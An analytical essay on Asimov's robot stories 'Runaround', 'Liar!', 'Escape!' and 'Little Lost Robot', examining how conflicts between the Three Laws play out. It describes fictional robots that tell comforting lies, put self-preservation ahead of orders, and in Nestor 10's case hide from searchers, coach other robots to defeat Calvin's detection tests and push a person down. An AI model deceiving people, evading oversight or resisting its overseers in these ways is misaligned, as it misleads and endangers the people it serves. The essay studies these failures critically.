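Two modern summaries get this part of the story wrong. One, Vanderbilt University Libraries' exhibition note *Runaround*, describes the conflict as one between preserving human life and self-preservation. That would balance the First Law against the Third, so a robot's self-preservation could cancel its duty to save people. Asimov's plot depends on the First Law overriding the Second and Third, which Powell insists "can't stand against" it.

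In the story, Powell doesn't mention the selenium to Speedy, but gives it a different and much more immediate reason to act. According to The Conversation, the men put themselves in danger and tell Speedy that they will die if it doesn't get the selenium. They never try this plan. It would be reasonable, since it would make the errand itself a First Law matter, but it might not have worked, because the photocells would take another three or four days to fail and Speedy was barely making sense.

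### The rescue and the rider rule

Powell rides a slow robot out into the sunlight alone. About three hundred yards from Speedy, he gets down and walks until he is too far from the cliff to get back alive on foot or on the slow robot, and only Speedy is fast enough to save him.

Powell calls out that the sun will kill him unless he gets back to the shade. Speedy takes one step toward him, stops and starts a song from *Iolanthe*. Then the old robot begins to move. It apologizes for breaking its rule against walking without a human rider: "I must not move without a Master upon me, but you are in danger." Powell orders it to stay away and then to stop, but it keeps coming. He stumbles backward to avoid it, shouting to Speedy that he is dying. Speedy, suddenly coherent and very confused about what it has been doing, seizes him and carries him to the shade.

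The rider rule dates from the first talking robots, when the manufacturer was trying to head off a ban on robots on Earth. Donovan remarks that its efforts didn't help. The rule outranks the Second Law, though it isn't one of the Three Laws itself. When Powell first orders one of the old robots to follow him, it refuses until he mounts it.

On Mercury this precaution puts the men in danger. The old robots can stand the sunlight and could walk from the tunnel exit to the pool and back in about an hour and a half. But each must carry a rider, who would be dying within half an hour. Without the rider rule, Powell and Donovan could have sent all six robots to look for selenium and waited indoors.

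The old robot does break the rule, which shows that the men had another option. If a human in danger can make one of these robots walk without a rider, the men might have told all six robots that both humans would die without selenium, and sent the robots out alone. Neither man thinks of this. The plan might have failed for the same reason as with Speedy, because a death several days away sets up too weak a potential, but trying it would have been much safer than what Powell did.

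The old robot follows the written ranking with no sign of hesitation, as Powell's danger overrides first the rider rule and then his direct orders. But its obedience to the First Law does little to help him, because the robot is too slow to get him to the shade in time and he wants it out of the way so that Speedy will come. A cleverer robot might have understood that it could best save Powell by staying back.

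When Powell tells Speedy that his life is at stake, the robot takes only one step forward. It comes to him only after he has been in the heat for longer and cries out that he is dying. Perhaps its confused brain needed time to understand him, or perhaps the First Law, too, has a potential that grows as the harm comes closer. Powell assumes that this potential will always outweigh those of the other two laws once the robot perceives the danger, but he isn't sure the plan will work on a robot in Speedy's state, and he calls it desperate.

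Once the First Law takes over, Speedy's symptoms disappear. In the model, changing *S* or *U* only moves the robot closer to the pool or farther from it, but the First Law pulls it toward Powell, wherever he is, strongly enough to make both other potentials irrelevant. Speedy has one choice that fully satisfies the First Law, and he seems to suffer no lasting mental harm. The robot in "Liar!" breaks down permanently because every choice open to it would break that law.

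### Did the Laws work?

One can read "Runaround" as a story in which the Laws work as designed. Speedy's brain isn't faulty, and the robot avoids danger as its manufacturer intended. Powell tells it afterward that he doesn't blame it. The potentials in its brain behave so regularly that two non-specialists can diagnose the trouble from the edge of a cliff, and when a human life is clearly at stake, the First Law prevails. On this reading, Donovan gave a poor order to a robot whose special caution the manufacturer had mentioned in its advance notices.

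Other readers blame the manufacturer's adjustment. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives Speedy's strengthened Third Law as its example of a conflict between modified versions of the Laws. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), a review, describes much of *I, Robot* as an exploration of how changing the strength or order of rules "leads to unintended consequences".

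The text of the Third Law supports them, since it makes no exception for casual orders or expensive robots. Speedy has a clear order from an authorized human, no conflict with the First Law and the physical ability to reach the pool, but for hours it doesn't go. This is disobedience under the wording Powell recites.

A defender of the design could reply that the written Laws only summarize the potentials the engineers built. This fits Asimov's later remark that the Laws put the basic design of the robot brain into words. But people rely on the summary, so it needs to be accurate. It isn't accurate for Speedy's model, since Donovan could have known the Three Laws by heart and still expected Speedy to fetch the selenium.

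The manufacturer could have kept the ranking intact by limiting how strong the Third Law could become. In the model, *S* would have to stay below the value of *U* for the weakest order anyone might give. The extra caution could then never override an order. It could affect only the choices that Speedy's orders left open, such as which route to take. If the manufacturer wanted to protect its investment from careless owners, it needed a robot that would sometimes put its own safety before an order, which the Third Law forbids.

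The second reading seems better, although the first is right that nothing in Speedy malfunctioned. The manufacturer built a robot whose priorities differed from the ones it had published. This might have done little harm if the extra caution had made Speedy refuse the job and come home. Instead, the manufacturer left a range of situations in which the robot would neither finish a job nor abandon it, and apparently nobody had tested what it would do in them.

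The men don't solve this problem either. After the rescue, Donovan sends Speedy for selenium again and tells it to get it "at all cost". Speedy is back in 42 minutes and three seconds. But Donovan has also sent it to a different pool, where there may be no gas, so a casual order might also have worked. The trip therefore doesn't prove that an urgent order is enough to overcome the strengthened Third Law. That law is still as strong as before in Speedy, and neither man suggests asking the manufacturer to change it.

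## "Liar!": a robot that counts hurt feelings as harm

Powell rescues Speedy by appealing to the First Law. In "Liar!" (1941), Asimov has the First Law itself destroy a robot.

The story takes place in 2021 at the U.S. Robots plant. The company has made thirty-three ordinary robots of the RB model, but the thirty-fourth, RB-34 or "Herbie", can read minds. Nobody knows why, but something unusual must have happened during the 75,234 operations it takes to make a positronic brain. Milton Ashe, a young company officer, discovers the ability when he realizes that Herbie has been replying to his unspoken thoughts. Three other people know: Alfred Lanning, the director; Peter Bogert, a mathematician; and Susan Calvin, the robopsychologist. They try to find the cause and hide the discovery from the rest of the staff, because opponents of robots could exploit it.

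### What Herbie tells people

Calvin's job is to study Herbie himself. She brings him physics textbooks, which he finds too simple to be interesting. He prefers romantic novels because feelings are the complicated part of what he sees in people's minds, and fiction helps him understand them.

Herbie knows that Calvin, who is thirty-eight, is secretly in love with Ashe and sure that he could never love her. He tells her that Ashe loves her. When she remembers a pretty visitor whom Ashe spent a whole day trying to impress, Herbie assures her that the woman is Ashe's first cousin and that there is no romance between them. Calvin is overjoyed. She says she sometimes used to pretend exactly this, so Herbie probably found the idea in her mind.

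Bogert brings Herbie some calculations that Lanning disputes. Herbie says that he sees no mistake in them and that Bogert is the better mathematician. Bogert also hopes to succeed Lanning, who is nearly seventy, so he asks whether Lanning is thinking of resigning. Herbie falsely answers that Lanning has already resigned, that the resignation will take effect once they have solved the mystery of the mind-reading, and that Bogert will be the next director.

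Herbie treats Lanning differently. When Lanning tests him on the same mathematics, Herbie reaches Lanning's conclusion in a quarter of the time and supports his objection to Bogert's method. But when Lanning asks what went wrong during Herbie's assembly, the robot claims not to know.

Calvin later works out why Herbie gives these answers. The First Law forbids harm, Herbie counts disappointment as harm, and he can see in advance which answer will disappoint. He therefore tells people what they want to hear. Calvin wants Ashe to love her, and Bogert wants Lanning's job. Both mathematicians want to be right, and neither wants a machine to solve a problem that he can't.

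Calvin describes Herbie as answering questions, but he also tells her things she hasn't asked to hear. When he first offers to tell her what Ashe thinks, she says she doesn't want to know and orders him to keep quiet, but he tells her anyway. The Second Law requires him to obey her order unless doing so conflicts with the First. She is already unhappy, and if unhappiness is harm, the First Law's inaction clause doesn't let him stay silent when a few words would cheer her up. So he has a reason to volunteer comforting lies, even to somebody who has told him to stop talking.

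### How the lies come apart

Each lie works only until the person who believes it learns the facts or discusses it with someone else. The lie Bogert believes lasts a day. When Lanning decides to refer the problem to an outside board, Bogert, who wants the credit for solving it, forbids the referral and announces that he is the new director. Lanning suspends him, and they go to Herbie to settle the matter.

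At about the same time, Ashe shows Calvin a sketch of a house he wants to buy and tells her he is marrying the visitor. Calvin stumbles away to Herbie's room, where Herbie tells her she is dreaming and that Ashe will love her when she wakes. This lie is much more dangerous than the first, since Calvin could believe it only by losing touch with reality. But the truth would hurt her at once, and Herbie has no other comfort to offer. When she comes to her senses and realizes what he has been doing, he says, "I had to!"

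Lanning and Bogert then come in and question Herbie together. Herbie denies having discussed Lanning with Bogert. When Bogert tells him to repeat what he said the day before, he begins to answer and stops. Lanning asks, "Have I resigned?" Herbie shakes his head very slightly and says nothing more. He could please each man separately, but with both in the room, any answer will hurt one of them.

### The dilemma that destroys him

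Calvin is sure that Herbie knows what went wrong in the assembly, and she asks him for the solution. He says he can't give it because Lanning and Bogert don't want him to. They insist that they do, but Herbie replies that he can see deeper in their minds that they want to find it themselves and that losing face to a machine would hurt them. Lanning offers to leave while Herbie tells Calvin, but Herbie says the men would still know where the answer came from.

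Calvin then points out that the men want the solution and know he has it, so his refusal hurts them too. She repeats over and over that he mustn't tell them because that would hurt them, and that he must tell them because keeping silent would also hurt them. Herbie backs against the wall, falls to his knees, screams and collapses. Calvin says that he is insane and will never speak again.

The table below sets out his choices. The scores are an illustration and have no basis in the story.

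| Herbie's choice | How it hurts Lanning and Bogert | Harm score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell them the solution | They lose face to a machine | 4 |
| Tell only Calvin | They know the solution came from him, so they lose face anyway | 4 |
| Say nothing | They want the solution and know he is withholding it | 6 |

A ban on harm permits only choices with a score of zero, and this list has none. Herbie can't escape by saying nothing, because that hurts too. Choosing a lower score doesn't help him either, because a simple ban forbids a 4 just as it forbids a 6. A rule telling him to choose the lowest score would always permit at least one act, however bad the choices were.

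In the stories, a robot can suffer a breakdown, a permanent mental collapse, when every available choice breaks the First Law. Herbie's conflict is within the First Law, so no higher law can settle it, whereas the First Law could still override both of the lower laws that conflicted in Speedy's case.

Calvin's dilemma is weaker in the 1941 magazine version, where the First Law has no inaction clause. Herbie could perhaps have stayed silent and argued that silence is not an injury. In the 1950 book, Bogert recites the law with the inaction clause, which makes silence a violation whenever speaking would prevent harm.

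Calvin's distress may have contributed to the breakdown as well as her logic. A few minutes earlier, when Herbie could not answer the question about the resignation without hurting somebody, he fell silent. Calvin's argument rules out silence too. But as he begs her to stop, he tells her to close her mind, which is "full of pain and frustration and hate". He is reading the suffering he has caused her while she tells him that he must never cause any. Someone calmer might have made the same argument and done him less damage. Lanning accuses her of destroying Herbie on purpose. She doesn't deny it, and says he deserved it.

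### Why his version of the First Law fails

When Bogert recites the First Law, Calvin asks him what kind of harm it means, and he says any kind. She lists hurt feelings, a deflated ego and the loss of one's hopes. The law's wording doesn't exclude any of them. If it limited harm to bodily injury, Herbie could have told the truth. But a robot could then torment someone for years without touching them, and the law would have allowed Herbie's attempt to convince Calvin that she was dreaming. A sensible definition would include driving a person mad and exclude hurting a mathematician's pride, but there are many cases between the two, and the First Law doesn't specify which of them count as harm.

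Robots with the same definition of harm can have very different duties because they differ in what they can detect. Lanning begins to ask what a robot would know about hurt feelings, then remembers that Herbie reads minds. An ordinary robot can upset people without any conflict, as "Robbie" shows. Robbie keeps refusing to give Gloria a ride when she threatens to cry, and gives in only when she threatens to stop telling him stories. Later, he leaves when her mother sends him away, although Gloria is holding back a sob. Herbie might not have been able to refuse her or leave.

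Herbie's ability to perceive hurt feelings makes him almost unusable, because each additional kind of harm he can perceive rules out more of what he can do or say. Engineers normally expect better sensors to have the opposite effect, making a machine safer and more useful. His perception also prevents people from giving him permission to hurt them. People often accept a small hurt to get something they value more, as when a patient asks a doctor for an honest diagnosis. Lanning and Bogert try to do the same, but Herbie perceives their reluctance despite what they say. The First Law has no exception for consent, and even if it did, Herbie would have to decide whether theirs was sincere.

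Herbie also misjudges later harm. The truth about Ashe would have hurt Calvin at once. The lie makes her happy for a while, and she starts wearing makeup and talking as if something good had happened to her. When she learns the truth, she feels the original disappointment and also the humiliation of having believed that Ashe loved her. Herbie could surely have foreseen this, since he could read Ashe's mind as well as hers. Speedy makes a similar mistake when it stays in thin gas for hours without adding up the damage.

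The inaction clause forbids a robot to let someone come to harm, and nothing in it suggests that only the next few minutes count, so vague wording doesn't explain this mistake. Herbie's lie to Calvin breaks the law it was meant to satisfy. But correcting his sense of time wouldn't have saved him from the final dilemma, which he could survive only with a way to choose between harms. A more farsighted Herbie would have told Calvin the truth about Ashe, perhaps gently, and might still have collapsed when both answering and refusing would hurt Lanning and Bogert.

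### How the Brain survives a similar problem

In "Escape!" (*Astounding*, August 1945, under the title "Paradoxical Escape"), a company tries to use a dilemma to sabotage a rival. Consolidated Robots brings U.S. Robots five tons of data and asks for the Brain, U.S. Robots' thinking machine, to design an engine for interstellar travel. Consolidated offers $200,000, construction costs and a share of the profits for a solution, or $100,000 for an explanation of why there isn't one. U.S. Robots suspects a trap because Consolidated's own thinking machine has broken down, apparently while working on the same data.

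Lanning explains how this could happen. A machine with the Laws can't offer a solution that involves human deaths, so it can't solve a problem if every solution involves them. If people also demand an answer urgently enough, the machine can neither answer nor refuse. Calvin adds that a mild dilemma disorders half of a robot's relays, and the worst burns out every path in its brain.

She thinks the Brain has a better chance than Consolidated's machine, a huge calculator with no personality. The Brain has the personality of a child. It takes life less seriously and is slower to recognize a dilemma, which should give it time to reject the dangerous part of the data before any damage is done. She plans to feed in the data one sheet at a time. She warns the Brain that some sheet may involve harm or even death, and tells it not to get excited: "we don't mind -- not even about death". When it comes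 to that sheet, it should stop and hand it back.

The Brain takes in the equivalent of seventeen thick volumes of mathematical physics without handing anything back, and cheerfully offers to build a ship. When Powell and Donovan go aboard to inspect the ship, it takes off with them inside. It has no controls they can use, no showers, and nothing to eat or drink except beans and milk. The radio receives messages but can't send any. Then the ship jumps 300,000 parsecs, beyond the edge of the Galaxy, and both men experience dying. Powell hears an advertisement for coffins and a crowd waiting to enter Hell, while Donovan hears a sermon on hellfire. Then they revive, and the ship eventually brings them home.

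Calvin works out that the crew die during the jump because matter and energy cannot exist in their usual form. Consolidated's machine broke down when it reached the deaths. The Brain reached the same point, but because Calvin had made death seem less important, it could look at the equation again, and it saw that the passengers would come back to life on the other side. The conflict still slightly unbalanced it, and it took refuge in practical jokes, including the beans and the voices from Hell.

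Lanning and Bogert's assurances fail with Herbie because he can tell they aren't true. Calvin's assurance to the Brain isn't true either. She minds about death so much that she trembles while waiting for the Brain to reply, and she avoids mentioning the subject to it for weeks. But the Brain can't read minds, so it believes her and keeps working long enough to find the correct solution.

Calvin's success was partly luck. She wanted the Brain to reject the dangerous sheet, but it accepted the sheet and sent two men through the jump without asking them. She later tells the others that the whole affair was her fault. If the deaths had been permanent, the First Law would presumably have stopped the Brain, since Calvin says she lowered the importance of death without removing it. Still, a few words from a trusted person weakened the machine's reaction to human death. Calvin chose those words carefully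 and didn't predict their effect, and someone with worse intentions might have gone further.

The two stories also treat harm very differently. Herbie can't bring himself to embarrass two mathematicians. The Brain terrifies two men for fun, which is a great deal of harm by Herbie's standard, yet Calvin says it "meant no harm". The Brain is childish, slightly unbalanced and unable to read minds, which could explain the difference within the stories. But both machines are supposed to follow the same First Law, and someone who knew only its text would not have predicted either result.

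### Choosing the lesser harm

Asimov eventually gave his robots a way out of Herbie's dilemma. In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), set long after Calvin's time, her encounter with a mind-reading robot has become a legend. The detective Elijah Baley is investigating the mental destruction of Jander, a robot that looks human. Jander's designer, Han Fastolfe, explains that a modern robot would not break down as the one in the legend did, because it would compare the harms and choose the smaller one. If the harms were exactly equal, it would pick one unpredictably and, in the line that Clarke quotes, stop questioning its choice.

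With the scores in the table, such a robot would rule out silence, which scores 6, and pick at random between the other two choices, which both score 4. Lanning and Bogert would get their solution either way. Calvin's argument works on Herbie because he reopens the decision each time she repeats it, but repeating it would not affect a robot that had settled on an answer.

By the time of the novel, only someone extremely skilled could destroy an advanced robot with a dilemma. Fastolfe is the chief suspect because he admits that nobody else could have done it to Jander, though he denies doing it. Simpler robots remain vulnerable. Asimov shows a police messenger, a new model in service for only a month, stuck between two orders. Baley could free it by withdrawing his own order, but nobody could have freed Herbie that way, because neither of the harms he faced came from an order.

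Comparing harms also makes robot surgeons possible. A surgeon cuts people open, which the first half of the First Law forbids if a cut counts as an injury, but refusing to operate on someone who will otherwise die breaks the inaction clause. A robot that couldn't compare the two harms would be in Herbie's position with every patient. At the start of "The Bicentennial Man" (*Stellar #2*, 1976), Andrew Martin asks a robot surgeon for an operation that will damage him. The surgeon refuses because of the First Law, until Andrew tells it that he is a robot too. Evidently it can perform surgery that helps a human being, but not an operation that only does harm.

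In a way, robots had needed this ability from the start. Robbie needed this kind of judgment to rescue Gloria from the tractor in Asimov's first robot story, though Asimov made it explicit only in his later account.

### What the change costs

If a robot chooses the lesser harm, Gloria's father could not guarantee his wife that it is safe. He could promise only that it would never hurt their daughter unless it believed something worse would happen otherwise. That standard is reasonable for a surgeon, but it depends on the robot being right about the alternatives.

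Suppose a disease kills one in five patients, and an operation cures it but kills one in fifty. Without surgery, 200 out of 1,000 patients die. If a robot operates on all of them, only 20 die, so operating does less harm. But if the operation's risk is the same for everyone, about 16 of those 20 would have survived the disease. The robot has killed those 16 to save many more. Most people would accept this from a human surgeon, particularly if the patients had agreed to the risk, but a robot that does it is far from mathematically incapable of harm.

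In "Evidence" (1946), Calvin considers a harder case, in which a robot can stop a madman from setting fire to an occupied house only by killing him. She says the robot would do its best not to kill him, but that if he died, it would need psychotherapy because it might go mad from breaking the First Law to follow it in a higher sense. Such a robot falls somewhere between Herbie and the robots Fastolfe describes, because it can choose the lesser harm but the choice may destroy it afterward.

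One advantage of breakdown as a safeguard is that the robot fails before it can do damage, as Powell reminds Donovan in "Escape!". This protects people when the robot's next act would be an attack, but much less when they depend on the robot to keep working, as a patient does halfway through an operation. A robot that compares harms keeps working in both cases, so if its comparison is wrong, there may be nothing in its brain to stop it.

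The comparison can go wrong in the ways that misled Herbie. Somebody still has to decide how much an hour's embarrassment counts against a delay in solving an important problem, and whether harm to five people is five times as bad as harm to one. The robot also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose that the truth about Ashe would cause Calvin 5 units of harm immediately, while the lie would cause none that day and 9 units later. A robot that compared only the immediate harms would choose the lie, as Herbie did, and would feel no conflict.

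Choosing at random makes a robot unpredictable in the cases where its owner might most want to know what it will do. A robot that stops questioning its decision can't get stuck as Herbie did, but it may be slow to notice when the harms are no longer equal.

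## "Little Lost Robot": a First Law with half its text removed

The robots in Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947) can't weigh a tiny risk to a human against anything else. They work at Hyper Base, a government research station in the asteroids where scientists are developing an engine for interstellar travel, and they keep interrupting the research to protect the scientists. The government therefore orders robots with half of the First Law missing, and in 2029 one of them disappears.

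### Why the managers cut the clause

Technicians at Hyper Base sometimes have to step into a field of gamma rays. A person can stay in a moderate field for half an hour without harm, but gamma rays destroy a positronic brain almost at once. Whenever a technician entered a field, the nearest robot ran in to drag him out. If the field was very weak, the robot succeeded, and work stopped until someone had cleared all the robots from the area. If the field was slightly stronger, the robot's brain collapsed before it reached the technician, and the station lost an expensive machine.

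Major-general Kallner, who heads the project, says that his staff tried to reason with the robots. The robots replied that a man who could safely stay for half an hour might forget and stay for an hour. The staff pointed out that the robots were risking their own existence on a remote chance, then ordered them "strictly and harshly" to keep out. Neither worked, because these robots rank self-preservation (the Third Law) and obedience (the Second) strictly below preventing harm to people (the First). Any chance of harm to a person therefore overrides every order.

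The government therefore had U.S. Robots build a few robots of the NS-2 model, known as Nestors, with a First Law that reads only "No robot may harm a human being." These robots don't have to prevent harm they don't cause. The wording is close to the law Asimov used in the magazine version of "Liar!", before he added the inaction clause.

The managers have a good case. The technicians understand the danger and take precautions, and the project has had only two accidents, neither fatal. The work matters enough that it received more than 80 percent of government funding for scientific research the previous year. The government asked for twelve modified robots, for use only at Hyper Base, and promised to destroy them once the engine was finished. The robots haven't hurt anybody in the nine months since the first ones arrived.

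Peter Bogert, the mathematician from "Liar!", adds that the company could hardly refuse, because the government offered it a fortune and threatened it with laws against robots. Susan Calvin learns about the change only when the government brings her and Bogert to Hyper Base to find the missing robot, and she says she would have resigned over it.

### How a robot could drop a weight on someone

Bogert challenges Calvin to name one way in which a modified robot could harm a human being. She describes a robot that drops a heavy weight toward a person:

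1. The robot lets go of the weight. It knows that it is strong and fast enough to snatch the weight away before it lands, so as far as it knows, letting go will not harm anyone. The shortened First Law allows this.
2. While the weight is falling, the robot changes its mind about catching it. Gravity is now moving the weight and the robot is doing nothing. Only the inaction clause would have required it to step in, and its brain has no such clause.
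3. The weight hits the person. The robot has caused an injury without making any decision that its First Law forbids.

The argument works only if the robot changes its mind after letting go of the weight. If it let go already intending not to catch the weight, it would know that letting go would injure someone, and even the shortened law would forbid that. The argument also assumes that the robot judges each decision separately. If it treated the drop and the failure to catch as a single act, it would count that act as harming a human being. The law's wording doesn't specify which way the robot should reason.

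Bogert calls this "an awful stretch of imagination". It is an unlikely way for a robot to attack someone, but many ordinary jobs involve starting something dangerous and stopping it in time. A robot might drive toward a crossing, intending to brake, or start a heavy press, intending to switch it off. An accident wouldn't require ill will. Suppose a modified robot drops a weight, intending to catch it, and somebody across the room orders it to come at once. A standard robot would catch the weight first because the First Law overrides the order. The First Law no longer requires the modified robot to catch the weight, so it could follow the order under the Second Law and let the weight fall.

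The inaction clause requires a robot to deal with dangers it creates itself as well as outside dangers such as gamma rays, but Kallner considers only the outside dangers. Without the clause, the ban on harm covers only the harm a robot expects when it acts. Clarke therefore concludes that the deletion undermined the half of the law that remained. Human legal systems often close the same gap by requiring people who create a danger to deal with it, even where there is no general duty to rescue strangers.

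### "Go lose yourself"

The missing robot, Nestor 10, worked with a young physicist named Gerald Black. On the morning it vanished, Black had broken a piece of equipment and lost five days of work, and he had had no mail from home for a couple of weeks. The robot kept asking him to repeat an experiment he had abandoned a month earlier. Black swore at it and told it, "Go lose yourself."

A cargo ship has just delivered the last two modified robots to the station. It is also carrying sixty-two standard NS-2s to other customers, but Kallner's staff count sixty-three robots on board. The robots look identical because U.S. Robots leaves serial numbers off all NS-2s to conceal which ones it has modified. Nestor 10 has been at the station for only a month and shows no wear. All sixty-three robots say they have never worked at Hyper Base.

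Calvin makes Black repeat the order in his exact words and tone, which embarrasses him badly. She needs to know both because they help determine how strongly the order acts on the robot. Donovan's order to Speedy was casual, but Black gave his in a fury. He was speaking figuratively, but the robot took him literally.

The Second Law now hinders the search. The searchers order every robot to tell the truth, but Nestor 10 already has an order to stay lost. Bogert explains that Black gave that order with the greatest possible urgency and had the most authority over the robot, so nobody else can override it. The written Second Law mentions neither urgency nor authority. Clarke reads the Laws as treating all humans alike, so that one person could cancel another's order. On that reading, Nestor 10 should step forward when Calvin asks.

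Neither Bogert nor Calvin considers having Black withdraw the order himself. In *The Robots of Dawn*, Baley frees the police messenger by doing this. Nestor 10 might have suspected a trick, but trying would have taken very little effort.

The missing clause also rules out the method Powell used on Speedy, putting himself in danger. Someone could bring a standard robot out of hiding by convincing it that a person would be hurt unless it came forward. Nestor 10 has no duty to prevent that harm, so the order to hide would still apply.

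Calvin spends five hours asking all sixty-three robots the same questions. Bogert compares their wording and the speed of their replies and finds nothing unusual. He would like to use a computer for a finer analysis but worries that the secret would leak. Calvin wants a difference that anyone can see, because a wrong guess based on a small irregularity would let Nestor 10 leave with the ship. Her alternative is to destroy all sixty-three robots, which she proposed as soon as she heard about the problem. At $30,000 each, that would cost about $1.9 million, and Bogert won't agree to it.

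### Calvin's three tests

Calvin's tests all use the same basic arrangement. Each robot waits in its own wooden cell, facing a person in a chair at the center of the room. A weight falls toward the person, and at the last moment a beam of force knocks it aside. The robots' reactions should reveal which one lacks the inaction clause.

| Test | What a standard robot should do | What Nestor 10 should do | Result |
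| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling weight only, ten drops | Spring forward every time | Hesitate on the first drop | All 63 spring forward normally |
| Weight, with supposedly deadly cables in the way, one drop | Try to cross and save the man | Stay seated | All 63 stay seated |
| Weight, with supposedly deadly radiation in the way, one drop | Stay seated | Start forward | 62 stay seated, one takes two steps |

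In the first test, the First Law makes the standard robots jump at every drop, even though by the third or fourth they must know that the man is safe. Nestor 10 is free to stay where it is. Bogert hopes that the first drop will surprise it, so that it starts late. A photocell records when each robot has moved five feet, and over the ten drops every robot speeds up in the normal way.

Nestor 10 knows what a standard robot would do and does it just as fast, so the test can't catch it. Bogert explains that a robot's voluntary and forced movements take about the same time, whereas a person pretending to flinch would probably be slower than someone who really flinched.

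For the second test, Calvin tries to make this imitation impossible. She has high-voltage cables laid between the robots and the man, too many to jump over, and tells the robots that touching one is fatal, but a relay will cut the current as soon as a robot steps on a cable. She expects the First Law to drive the standard robots across. Nestor 10 has no duty to save the man and no order to cross, so the Third Law should keep it in its seat. An order to cross would have spoiled the test, because the Second Law overrides the Third.

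The weight falls once, and none of the sixty-three robots moves. Calvin is horrified.

### How one argument changes sixty-two robots

Calvin questions the robots one at a time. The twenty-eighth tells her that it would gladly give up its existence to save a human being. But it says the cables would have killed it before it reached the man, so he would have died anyway, and if it survived, it might save somebody else one day. Calvin has already heard this argument twenty-seven times. The robot admits that another robot suggested it when they were all talking the night before, but it doesn't know which one.

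The argument is sound if its premises are true. Running to certain destruction doesn't prevent harm if the man will be crushed anyway. Clarke takes the story to show that when a robot knows it is powerless to help, the First Law stops applying and the Third takes over. He adds that this depends on the robot's ability to analyze a decision, since the Laws themselves don't mention hopeless cases. The point about future rescues also gives a robot a First Law reason to protect itself.

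The other robots still have the complete First Law, but Nestor 10 has given them a reason to believe that the law doesn't require them to move. In this situation they behave as if they lacked the inaction clause too, which is what Nestor 10 needs to stay hidden.

The reason is also wrong, although none of the robots knows it. The relay would have cut off the current, so any of them could have crossed the cables safely. If the beam had failed, sixty-two robots with a working First Law would have watched a man die when they could have tried to save him. A robot will not attempt a rescue if someone convinces it that the attempt is hopeless.

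Calvin made this possible by describing the test to the robots in advance and then leaving them together. She expected sixty-three separate reactions, but the robots talked to each other and all acted on the same argument.

This argument might have solved part of the problem that led the managers to change the First Law. The old robots kept running into gamma fields that destroyed them before they could reach anyone. Kallner's staff failed to persuade them that the technicians were in no real danger. In the first test, standard robots also jump even when they have good reason to think the man is safe. But they stay put when they believe they can't reach him. If the staff had explained that a robot couldn't survive long enough to help, the station might have lost fewer robots. The explanation wouldn't have worked in the weakest fields, where robots could reach the technicians and drag them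 out.

Calvin now wants the robots kept apart. Kallner says he can't find separate quarters for sixty-three of them. She threatens to make the affair public unless he separates or destroys them, and he threatens her with prison. Then Black reports fresh scratches on the inside of the lock to the ship's robot compartment. Calvin believes Nestor 10 is preparing to seize the ship.

### The test that works

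Calvin decides to look for a difference that has nothing to do with the First Law. Standard and modified NS-2s both leave the factory able to detect radiation but unable to tell one kind from another. At Hyper Base, however, the technicians teach the modified robots physics, so Nestor 10 can distinguish gamma rays from harmless infrared.

Bogert interviews each robot alone. He tells it that a man will be in danger and that gamma rays between it and the man would kill it instantly. The fourteenth robot asks how it could save the man if it would only destroy itself. Bogert agrees that it might as well stay seated if it detects the radiation, but says that it would be different if there were no dangerous radiation. After its interview, each robot goes straight to its cell without a chance to talk to the others.

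Bogert is tempted to add physics questions that might catch Nestor 10 directly. Calvin forbids it because the robot could easily pretend not to know the answers, and the questions would warn it about the real test. She lets him ask casually whether each robot has ever worked with gamma rays.

Calvin sits in the chair herself. She has arranged the circle so that she can watch the robots that seemed even slightly unusual in earlier tests. Bogert watches the other side, and cameras film every robot. Then Black floods the space with infrared.

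The standard robots detect radiation, assume it is the deadly kind and stay seated. Nestor 10 recognizes it as infrared, which couldn't stop a robot from saving Calvin. It expects the others to run forward, so it gets up to do the same. It takes two steps before it remembers that the others can't identify the radiation, and by then Calvin is pointing at it.

The earlier tests failed because Nestor 10 could predict how a standard robot would behave. This time its extra knowledge makes the prediction wrong. The cells are closed off from one another and the weight falls quickly, so it can't wait to see what the others do. Keeping the robots apart also prevents it from telling the others that infrared is harmless. If it had told them, they would all have run forward together.

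Calvin thinks pride contributed to Nestor 10's mistake. The robot liked to believe that robots knew more than people, so for a moment it forgot, or preferred not to remember, that humans had taught it something the other robots didn't know. A simpler explanation, which would also account for the two steps, is that it had only an instant to decide and forgot to allow for what the others didn't know.

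The test could easily have failed. If Nestor 10 had remembered a fraction of a second earlier, all sixty-three robots would have stayed seated again. Calvin admits that she didn't explain her plan to Kallner beforehand because she wasn't certain it would work. The test would also have failed if one of the two newly arrived modified robots had hidden on the ship, because neither had learned any physics yet and it would have stayed seated with the rest.

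Clarke concludes that people who rely on built-in laws need what he calls robot audit, a way to check that each robot has those laws and to detect any change to them. Hyper Base had no such check, and its staff identified the modified robot only because of something the robot had learned after it left the factory.

### The attack on Calvin

Calvin orders Nestor 10 to come to her. It approaches slowly, talking in fragments about its order to stay lost, its intelligence and the disgrace of being found by a weak, slow human. Then it puts an arm on her shoulder and pushes her to the ground, saying no one must find it. Black floods the area with gamma rays for five seconds, which destroys the robot's brain but is too brief to hurt Calvin.

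The falling-weight argument doesn't explain this, because Nestor 10 is pushing Calvin down itself, not letting an outside force injure her. Even the shortened First Law forbids it to harm her. Calvin says afterward that it wasn't exactly attacking her but trying to, and that what was left of the First Law was still holding it back.

Her explanation fits the idea that laws act on a robot with different strengths. Bogert has conceded that the modified brains are less stable, although "within the border of safety". Black's order was extremely strong, and the robot would fail to carry it out if it were discovered. If cutting the clause weakened the whole First Law, a very strong order might almost overcome even the ban on direct harm. Someone who knew only the shortened text would expect the robot never to touch her.

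Calvin has found two separate dangers in the change. The example of the falling weight shows a gap in what the shortened law forbids, which a perfectly stable robot could exploit. The attack suggests that the law has also lost some of its force. No robot in the story exploits the gap, so the argument about the weight remains a convincing thought experiment.

### What was to blame?

Nothing would have happened without Black's order, but angry people say such things all the time, and a robot built for a stressful workplace should be able to cope with them. A standard robot might have hidden too. When Calvin first hears about the search, she asks why any of the other sixty-two robots wouldn't do instead. If Nestor 10 had been a standard NS-2, the station could have taken another one and let the ship leave.

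Calvin puts more weight on resentment. She tells Bogert that all normal life resents domination, especially by something it considers inferior, and that only the First Law keeps robots submissive. Her view is surprisingly dark for someone so biased in favor of robots. The robot's last words, full of wounded pride, support her.

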